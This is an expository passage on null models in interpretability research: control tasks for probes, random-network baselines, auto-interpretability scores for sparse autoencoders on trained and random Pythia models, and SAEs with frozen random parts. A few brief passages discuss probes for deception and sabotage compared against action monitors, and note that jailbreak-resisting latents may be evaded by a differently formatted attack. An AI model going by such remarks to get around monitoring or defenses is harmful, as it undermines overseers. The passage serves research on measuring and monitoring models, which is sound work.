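A powerful probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by changing the labels and leaving the network unchanged. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

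They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word based on its context, using news text labeled with 45 tags.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million. The larger probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it can also memorize random tags with 92.8 percent accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the memorization with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.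 Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not help.

Hewitt and Liang also ran the control task on an untrained network. On the real tags, a linear probe scored 96.3 percent on the untrained network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, so training seemed to add almost nothing. On the control tags, the same probe scored 75.7 percent on the untrained network and 65.2 percent on ELMo. Individual words were harder to identify in ELMo's second layer, yet the probe predicted their real tags just as well, which suggests that the probe relied on something ELMo had learned. Hewitt and Liang also cite a 2018 finding by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman that trained networks clearly outperform untrained ones when the probe gets fewer training examples, since memorizing each word's tag takes many examples.

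These results also show a weakness of selectivity. The same linear probe's control accuracy varied by more than 10 points depending on the network, so control accuracy measures both the probe's capacity and how easily it can identify words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

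Two alternatives appeared in 2020. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The number is higher when the probe is harder to learn or describe, so a probe that memorizes a long list scores badly, and no separate control is needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. It proposes control functions, which keep the real labels and simplify the activations. For example, a control function can replace a word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. The drop in information about the tag shows how much the context contributed.

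### One hundred untrained copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with untrained networks into a formal test. Its main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the sentence was favorable. They then did the same with 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT and calculated a p-value for each layer.

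Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. A randomized BERT still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn from the training sentences which vectors go with praise. The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the test could have missed a small gain. With 1,000 sentences, each accuracy has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, and the effect relative to the random copies rose toward the later layers.

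For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always choosing the most common tag. The paper points out that the other layers contain information about the tags, but much of it was already available from the individual words.

The third example held up against the random baseline. Earlier work had reported that language models contain a map of the world, because a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The team tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model, by randomizing everything except the word vectors at the input. The probe explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training those layers clearly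 had an effect. But the paper describes the improvement as slight, and the number of standard deviations is large partly because the random networks barely differ from one another. Most of the map is in the word vectors, which the model also learned during training, so this null measures only what the later layers add, not how much the whole model learned.

### The Othello board

The paper adds that a useful contrast would be a property that no linear probe could decode from the words alone. The state of the board in the game Othello comes close. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A disc can change color many times, so its color depends on the whole sequence of moves.

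*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", without showing it a board or the rules. After training on randomly generated games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the untrained network. When the researchers left out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorized games.

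They then trained probes with a hidden layer to read the state of each square. The probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network and less than 2 percent wrong on the best layer of the trained network. Probes on the untrained network still got most squares right because the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied. Those on the trained network did better mostly on the colors, which depend on the flips.

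Linear probes did poorly at first because the researchers had labeled the discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher described the property differently from how the network encodes it.

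The result has held up in replications with other architectures and training setups, which Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) list in *MetaOthello*. They also trained their own networks on pairs of games. In one pair, both games followed the ordinary rules, but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98.

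A rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that it can make unrelated directions look alike. Chawla and colleagues therefore shuffled the probes' weights and rotated the results in the same way, which gave a similarity of 0.68. The real figure is well above 0.68, which would have meant nothing even though it looks high compared with zero. The researchers also changed the networks' predicted moves by adding the probes' directions to the activations, which is evidence that the networks use those directions.

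### Random labels in recent studies of reasoning

Control tasks are still part of the standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives them their own section. How much such a control shows depends on what the shuffling leaves unchanged.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to test whether a model has settled on an answer before its written reasoning reveals one. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers. Their probe takes the activations up to some point in the reasoning, weights each position by a learned amount, and predicts which of four options the model will choose as its final answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was right 87.98 percent of the time, averaged over all points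 in the reasoning. A linear probe on a single position reached 31.85 percent, and a probe trained on random labels reached 28.24 percent, which is close to chance.

The random-label control is too weak to show whether the probe reads out information or works out the answer itself, though Boppana and colleagues take the result as evidence that it reads out information. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words recur in the test data, so a powerful probe can score well by memorizing their labels. Here, even a very powerful probe would score at chance, because the test questions are new and random labels on the training questions don't help predict their answers. The result does rule out some mistakes in the procedure, such as test answers leaking into the training data.

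The comparison of layers is more informative. If the probe itself worked out the answers from the text, it should also succeed on the early layers, where the words are easy to identify. In DeepSeek-R1, probes succeeded only from about layer 20 onward. In GPT-OSS, probes also worked to a degree on some of the first few layers, so the argument is weaker for that model.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their controls to test for a specific shortcut. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 tasks, once with step-by-step reasoning and once directly. They then copied single activations from the reasoning run into the direct run and recorded whether the model answered correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict from the activation alone whether the copy would succeed. The probability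 that the probe ranked a successful activation above an unsuccessful one averaged 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model is. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all activations at the same position one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing positions. They also shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual activations and their labels.

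| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Mean selectivity, one label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Mean selectivity, shuffled within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Knowing the success rate at each position therefore improves on guessing by only 0.03 to 0.05, and the probes' scores depend mostly on something else. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 25 tasks on both models, but only 0.042 in the weakest case, questions about causation on Qwen.

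But the shuffle mixes labels from different questions, so it also removes any difference in labels between easy and hard questions. A probe that recognized only which questions are easy would still have positive selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that, and running the probe on an untrained network would measure how much of the result depends on what the models learned.

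Researchers testing probes for deception face the same choice. With random labels, even a probe that detects only the word "not" will score near chance on new conversations, so an untrained network or a classifier that reads only the text is a better null. Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage probes scored 98.7 percent, but their slight lead over monitors of the agents' actions is a better measure of what the activations add.

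### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A network can learn a property without using it. The usual test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network's performance drops. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that this often removes very little of the information about the property. For example, if a layer stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read the value from the second. After the deletion, a new probe nearly always recovered the original accuracy in small networks that track either whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones or nested brackets.

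Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until the probes fell to chance or a fixed limit was reached. Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also deleted an equal number of random directions as a null. In two pretrained models fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, deleting 256 of the probes' directions removed 71 and 89 percent of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions removed less than 3 percent. In one small network, however, a new probe did no better than guessing at that layer after 23 deletions, yet the network solved the task as well as before.

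Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, found a similar gap in models that answer questions about images. Training had pushed certain internal vectors to resemble the relevant part of the image, on the assumption that the models would use them. When the researchers set these vectors to zero, added noise to them or replaced them with vectors from another image, accuracy changed by no more than about four points in any of the five versions tested. The two versions whose vectors best matched the images were the least accurate.

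## Sparse autoencoder features in untrained transformers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into thousands of units, called latents. Unlike a probe, it does not require the researcher to choose in advance which property to look for. Many latents respond to things a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Sparse autoencoders also find such readable latents in networks with random weights, and the usual automatic scores rate them about as highly as those from trained networks. This calls into question the common practice of treating readable latents as evidence of what a network has learned.

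### Superposition

The most obvious units to study in a network are its neurons, the individual numbers that make up an activation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the direction of the activation shows which one it is. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning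 each is absent most of the time. Under superposition, each neuron helps represent several features, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it receives, and it learns to reproduce that activation while using few of its hidden units. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths f:

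f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is silent unless its input exceeds a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. W_e is the encoder's table of weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training minimizes

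‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The first term penalizes errors in the copy and the second penalizes active latents, with λ setting the balance. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and instead keep the k strongest latents for each activation, setting the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated it but 0.13 percent of the training text. A member of the team rated latents and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

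### Automatic scores for descriptions

A dictionary of 100,000 latents is too large to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models. A model reads passages in which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. The latent's auto-interpretability score measures how well a model can use that description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. In the original method, from 2023, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token.

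Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests in 2024 that take less compute. In detection, the model is given the description and predicts which of several passages make the latent fire. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. If the description is "the word *vegetables*", a sentence with that word marked is a correct example and a sentence with "grows" marked is an incorrect one. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

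These tests measure how well a description predicts the latent's activity, not whether the network had to learn anything for that activity to occur.

### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores distinguish trained networks from random ones. They later revised the study and presented it at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

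- the ordinary trained model;
- the step-0 model, whose weights the developers saved before any training;
- a re-randomized model, in which normally distributed random numbers with the same mean and variance replace each trained weight matrix;
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens into vectors and the final activations into predictions;
- a control with the trained weights, in which fresh random noise replaces a token's input vector every time the token occurs.

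The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of text. Each had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and kept only the 32 strongest. The largest model's SAEs had 262,144 latents per layer. The team drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and complete the tests.

At every model size, the three random versions scored close to the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. Scores rose with size in every version except the control. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones, but the 1-billion-weight model showed no overall decline.

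The paper plots these averages without giving their values, but it lists fuzzing scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. The table summarizes these scores.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Step-0 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Re-randomized | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
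| Re-randomized, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Control with fresh noise | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

With so few latents, each mean has a margin of error of several hundredths, so the order of the first four rows is not meaningful. The gap between those four rows and the control is far too large to be due to chance.

The pattern persisted when the team trained SAEs on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents. In one of these checks, on the 1-billion-weight model, a tiny SAE had twice as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has captured most of what is in the activations, even for a trained model.

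Measures of reconstruction also did not clearly separate trained from random models. The re-randomized models scored closer to the trained model than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which re-randomizing preserves. A step-0 network differs from a trained one in both the size and the arrangement of its weights, so a re-randomized network is the better null model for testing what the arrangement contributes.

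### Why loss recovered cannot settle the question

One common SAE measure depends on the network's output. A researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's copies and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The loss L measures the prediction error, and the share of it that the SAE recovers is

1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

where L_SAE is the loss with the copies and L_zero is the loss with zeros in place of the activations. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3, which rises to 3.5 with the copies and to 10 with zeros. The SAE has then recovered 1 − 0.5/7, or 93 percent.

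A random model predicts no better than guessing. With about 50,000 possible tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.8, and replacing the model's activations with the SAE's copies or with zeros can't raise it much. If the loss is 10.80 with the original activations, 10.81 with the copies and 10.82 with zeros, the formula gives 50 percent. If the copies raise the loss by another 0.01, it gives zero. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the measure as meaningful only for the trained model. A low value for a random network would not show that the SAE had failed to describe its activations, because the network has no useful predictions to preserve.

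### Why random networks have readable latents

Like the randomized copies of BERT, a random Pythia model gives each token its own vector and transforms that vector with the same random weights every time. Skip connections carry part of it through to the late layers. Attention mixes in some information from earlier words, so each activation combines a part that is constant for the token with a part that varies with its context.

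An SAE can pick out such a signature easily. Activations in the largest Pythia model have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. Suppose the signature of "vegetables" accounts for half the squared length of the activation and the context for the rest. The activation's cosine similarity to the signature is then about 0.71, more than forty times the typical similarity for an unrelated token. A latent with a threshold anywhere between those two values will fire on "vegetables" and almost nothing else. The SAE has 262,144 latents for about 50,000 tokens, or about five per token. In the smallest model it has only 32,768, fewer than one per token, which may help explain why scores rise with model size.

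One latent in layer 24 of the re-randomized model responded only to "vegetables", and its description scored 0.96. Another, in layer 20, fired on "Stark" in the names of a town in Mississippi, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. The three names share only the token, and the token's identity is the only thing a random network reliably preserves.

The control removes the signature but keeps the trained weights. Its scores fall to chance, so the tests don't simply reward any description a language model writes. But scoring at chance also makes the control very easy to beat. Random networks score closer to the trained model than to the control, which mainly shows that the scores depend on recognizable tokens. It doesn't show that the trained and random networks represent the same things.

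A description can score highly even when it seems wrong. One latent in layer 16 of the re-randomized model fired on the letters "cou" in all five passages printed with it, including in the English "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama described the latent as firing on polite expressions of gratitude, and that description scored 0.946. The latent may also fire on words of thanks in other passages, or the judging model may have used clues other than the description. Either way, a researcher would not notice the mismatch from the score alone.

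### Does a random network preserve superposition or create it?

Recognizable tokens explain the readable descriptions, but not why random activations can be reconstructed so easily from a few latents. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The input may already be in superposition and the random network may preserve that superposition, or the network may make its input look sparser than it was.

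The first is simple to show for a single matrix. Suppose a few active features z produce an input x through a dictionary D, plus some normally distributed noise with covariance Σ. The input then follows

x ~ N(Dz, Σ)

and multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives

Wx ~ N(WDz, WΣWᵀ)

The same sparse features z describe the vectors before and after multiplication by the random matrix W. Only the feature directions change, from the columns of D to those of WD. The team also passed three sparse features, represented in two dimensions, through a small random network with a ReLU. The output still had a distinct arm for each feature, with fewer points between the arms than in the input.

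They tested the second explanation on artificial data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, SAEs recovered the known directions almost perfectly. They then passed both this data and a null dataset, normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation, through a random two-layer network. Before the network, SAEs needed much less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the data with features than in the noise. After the network, they needed nearly the same amount for both. Random networks thus produced fairly sparse outputs whether or not the input contained features.

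As with the artificial data, SAEs found somewhat more sparse structure in pretrained GloVe word vectors than in matched noise, though the gap was smaller. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random network again made them easier to describe sparsely.

Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full transformer, and the answer affects what one can conclude from good reconstruction. If random layers can create apparent sparsity from noise, one can't conclude that a network stores separate concepts just because an SAE rebuilds its activations from a few latents. Sparsity doesn't guarantee readability either, since the control's SAEs also used only 32 latents at a time and the descriptions of those latents scored no better than guessing.

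### The spread of a latent over tokens

The team suspected that the trained models contained more complex latents that the average scores concealed. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens each latent fires on, using the passages that activated it most strongly. The entropy is zero for a latent that fires only on "vegetables" and higher for one that fires equally on "funeral", "burial", "coffin" and "grave".

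Entropy rose with depth in the trained model, tended to stay low in the random models, and was high throughout in the control. The 16 individual latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B followed the same pattern.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean entropy, layers 0–12 | Mean entropy, layers 16–28 | Mean score, layers 0–12 | Mean score, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
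| Step-0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Control with fresh noise | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the later layers of this sample, the trained model's latents had about six times the entropy of the random models' latents but scored lower, perhaps partly because complex latents are harder to describe. For example, a trained latent in layer 28 fired on part of the name Procter, and all five passages printed with it mention Procter & Gamble. Llama described it only as short fragments of words, and the score was 0.713. A reader of the passages would probably have named the company.

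Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness, because the control's latents have high entropy but make no sense. It is more useful alongside the score. In random models, latents that fire on more tokens tend to have worse descriptions. This relationship is weaker in the trained model, where some latents have both high entropy and a high score. One in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.9, fired on the surnames of several film actors. Heap and colleagues conclude that only the transformers trained on language produce such latents.

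### Earlier comparisons and objections

Bricken and colleagues had already compared their one-layer transformer with a random one in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, trained an SAE on the result and found many latents that fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of text in recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could make little sense of them.

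On the automatic test, the random network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's. They formed two groups. In one, each latent's strongest activation fell on the same token in all 20 of its top examples, which made these latents very easy to score. The rest scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Among latents not tied to a single token, the trained network's scored higher, and the human rater also preferred the trained network's latents overall. The Pythia experiments showed that a problem already visible in 2023 also occurs in deeper and larger models.

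Bricken and colleagues also tested the latents' effects on the network's output. Each latent makes some next tokens more likely, and they asked a language model whether those tokens fitted the latent's description. The median score was 0.74 for latents of the trained network, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5, the level expected from guessing, for latents of the random network. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it has no direct information about what the later weights do with them. If a latent fires on Arabic script and also makes Arabic characters more likely to come next, the trained weights must connect the two. Such a match is better evidence of learning than a readable description, although the test is most straightforward in a one-layer network, where a latent acts almost directly on the output.

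Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves, and tested whether the latents corresponded to facts about the board, such as which piece stands on a given square. Latents from the trained models did much better than latents from models with random weights. As with the Othello probes, a single move rarely determines the state of a square, so a latent that recognizes one token is of little use for identifying the state of the board.

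When the Pythia results first appeared, several interpretability researchers objected that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so the experiments exposed a flaw in the scores and gave little reason to doubt SAEs themselves. The entropy results support this objection. In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the revised version, they claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, and they state that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

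The objection is right about the experiments, but researchers who report that most of an SAE's latents are interpretable usually rely on these same averages. For the claim to be much evidence about learning, they would need to exclude single-token latents from the scores or compare the scores with those of a random network.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the metrics in SAEBench, a standard test suite, by rerunning them with new seeds, applying them to artificial SAEs with known answers, and tracking them during training. Two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes and freezes parts of the SAE instead of the network the SAE is trained on.

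### Measures of abstractness since 2026

Recent studies have tried to measure directly whether a latent responds to a concept or just to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines latents that earlier methods would select as signs of reasoning. For each latent, it calculates the share of total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30 to 78 percent of the latents had more than half their activation on those 30 tokens. The average share ranged from 40 percent in a middle layer of one Gemma model to 71 percent in a layer of a larger one. Many latents in trained models, including some that look relevant to reasoning, are therefore also closely tied to particular words.

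A latent can respond to many tokens and still follow a superficial rule, such as firing on any punctuation mark. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) checks for this by blindly classifying 1,000 latents. The judge sees ten passages that strongly activate the latent, but not the type of SAE or the activation values. A latent passes only if one coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six passages and no rule about spelling, names, fixed phrases or formatting is enough on its own. The "vegetables" latent would fail, despite its almost perfect fuzzing score.

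*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) measures how abstract a latent is without using a language model as judge. It calculates how sensitive the latent's activation is to a small change in each earlier token's input vector. Squaring these sensitivities and dividing by their total gives each token's share of the influence, and the measure is the entropy of those shares. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. When a latent known to depend on context was compared with one tied to particular tokens, the contextual latent scored higher in 73 to 84 percent of pairs.

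They also applied it to latents that others had selected because changing them helps a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Most of the effective latents had low scores and responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent. A researcher who relied only on the latents' effect could easily have misunderstood how the defense worked, and a differently formatted attack might get past it.

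In Gemma 2 2B, average nonlocality rose through the first half of the network and then leveled off. Lin and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that later layers process more contextual information. But the same measure rose similarly when taken on the whole activation, so some of the increase may come from passing through more layers of attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens even when its weights are random. Running the measure on a re-randomized Gemma would show how much of the rise depends on training. Token entropy has already passed that test in Pythia, where it stayed low in the random models.

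*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) judges latents by their output weights. It counts a latent as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few of them. A latent that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" would qualify. It has a clear function but is hardly abstract in the sense Heap and colleagues meant. Latents from a random network should rarely pass, because training has not organized the network's output weights around related words. The test may therefore be better at detecting learning than at measuring abstractness.

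## Sparse autoencoders with random parts held fixed

The Pythia experiments randomized the language model and trained ordinary SAEs on it, to see whether a score depends on what the model learned. Another test is to keep the trained model, fix part of the SAE at random values and train the rest. This shows whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. A trained model's activations contain a great deal of information about the text, so an SAE might score well just by passing that information on, even if none of its latents corresponds to a feature the model uses.

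Researchers label individual latents, switch them off and steer models with them, so the latents themselves have to be right. Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs with random parts held fixed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in February 2026. They report that these SAEs match fully trained ones on standard measures, though how closely depends on which part the team froze and how firmly.

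### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team began with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. Each SAE also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time. For each true feature, the team then found the latent closest to it in direction. Even a random dictionary of this size would typically contain a latent with a cosine similarity of about 0.34 to a given feature, so the similarity must be much higher than that to count as recovery.

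The four SAE designs in the test differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a second data set, the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 data points and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in this data set, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common.

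In data like this, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity. An SAE that finds only those features has the right directions for over half of that activity, though it would be little help to a safety researcher looking for a rare feature. The result for equally common features is harder to excuse, because none of them was rare.

Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found an advantage for TopK on synthetic data. When another method started from a trained TopK dictionary, feature recovery began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. With a random dictionary, recovery began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

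Training settings may also matter. On a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had average cosine similarities to the true features of 0.31 to 0.50. Chanin trained the same three designs and two others with the benchmark's recommended settings, and nearly all scored between 0.56 and 0.79. The two sets of averages are not strictly comparable, because Chanin never matched two latents to the same feature.

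### Three SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of SAE on real activations:

- with a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random and the encoder learns when to use them;
- with a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction in the activations, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder;
- with a soft-frozen decoder, both parts learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

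The activations came from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and every version trained on the same 500 million tokens.

The team compared the SAEs on four measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Auto-interpretability is the accuracy of the latents' descriptions on the detection test, which here used 100 passages per latent. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe trained on a single latent, the one that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a favorable review, from other examples. Guessing gives 0.5 on both auto-interpretability and sparse probing.

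The RAVEL benchmark tests causal editing. For example, a researcher copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. The score averages the rate of intended changes and the rate at which other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average.

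| SAE | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | in a chart only | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder in this table already contains some information about the model, because its random directions were drawn with the same covariance as real activations. A frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly explained only 43 percent of the variance.

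### How close the match is

The paper's abstract compares the baselines with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved both the probing score and the editing score. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing.

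Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant, using three seeds per SAE. They made 30 comparisons across two designs, three layers and five baselines, since they tried two kinds of random start for each frozen part. Trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

| Trained SAE significantly better on | Against soft-frozen | Against fully frozen |
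|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Sparse probing | 2 of 6 | 19 of 24 |
| Causal editing | 0 of 6 | 20 of 24 |

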